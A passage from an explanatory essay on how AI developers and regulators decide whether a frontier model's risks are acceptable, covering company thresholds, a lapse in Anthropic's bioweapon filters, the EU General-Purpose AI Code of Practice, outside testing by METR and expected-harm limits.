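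It is not proof, because OpenAI had another reason to be careful. Its models had recently been involved in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused training new models for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI says Astra was not involved, but the incident might have led to a cautious release even without a Critical level, just as a flood may lead a country to build new dikes regardless of what is in its national risk register.

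A developer can also reach a threshold, adopt the right safeguard and fail to apply it everywhere. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap in which contractors exchanged messages with Anthropic's models without the automatic filters against biological weapons. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August risk report and downgraded the verdict it had given in February. A more precise assessment of the models would not have prevented this, because the failure was in carrying out a decision.

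Companies sometimes act without any threshold. In late November 2026, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next models from November to January to improve their security and alignment first, according to HuffPost Greece (*Anthropic*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this a precaution and said no incident or specific concern had prompted it.

Quantitative models have a weaker record of use so far. Murray and colleagues hope developers will use them to make release decisions and governments will use them to set limits, but they advise against relying on the models' current numbers. Security teams could already use the models' comparisons between steps of an attack to decide what to defend first.

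### Who decides what is acceptable

The European Union has tried to make release decisions more orderly with its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that helps developers show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers the most capable models and four kinds of large-scale risk, which Chin lists as cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

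Developers who sign the code must state how they will decide whether each risk is acceptable. Normally they define measurable tiers of risk based at least partly on what a model can do. At least one of these must be a tier the model has not yet reached. Developers must also allow a safety margin for errors in their assessments and safeguards. They may continue developing or release a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. Otherwise they must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it.

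The code does not specify how much risk is too much. A company sets its own tiers, runs or commissions the tests and decides whether its model has passed. Few people would accept this from the owner of a chemical plant. The company also earns money if the model passes, which gives it a motive to overlook a danger, much as some of the experts in the Dutch assessment had a motive to play one down.

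Anthropic's second threshold shows how much wording matters. It used to concern help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a later version requires that a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new wording seems harder to satisfy. In June the company judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold, even though, without safeguards, it "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That judgement would have been harder to defend under the old wording. The new description may well capture the real danger better, and the change doesn't show that Anthropic rewrote the threshold to get the answer it wanted.

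*Section 2*, a summary of tests of an earlier model, says that since February 2026 the company's policy has put less emphasis on whether a model crosses a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. An early 2026 document from Anthropic includes such an assessment together with a "risk-benefit determination", and lists informing the world about AI among the benefits of the company's work. Considering benefits is reasonable, since a licensing authority would do so too. But the company then has to weigh a small chance of mass death against faster research and better public information. Separate thresholds avoided that comparison, and making it raises the objection about a common unit again.

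Outside testers reduce the problem but don't remove it. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before its release, under an unpaid agreement. It examined whether the model would speed up AI research. It did not examine misuse or try to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. In October, Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR had questioned the method of the company's risk report but agreed that the risk was low. METR's second opinion is useful, but METR did not choose the limit.

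A government could set the limit itself. Murray and colleagues think it should express the limit as expected harm, because people can agree more easily on an amount of harm than on a list of abilities. Suppose a regulator allowed an expected loss of €100 million a year from the cyberattacks in the example. A developer who treated the errors in the four factors as independent would report €96 million and could release the model, but one who assumed that the errors move together would report €1.8 billion and could not. The regulator would therefore also have to prescribe which assumption to use, or developers could still decide whether to release the model by choosing the assumption themselves.
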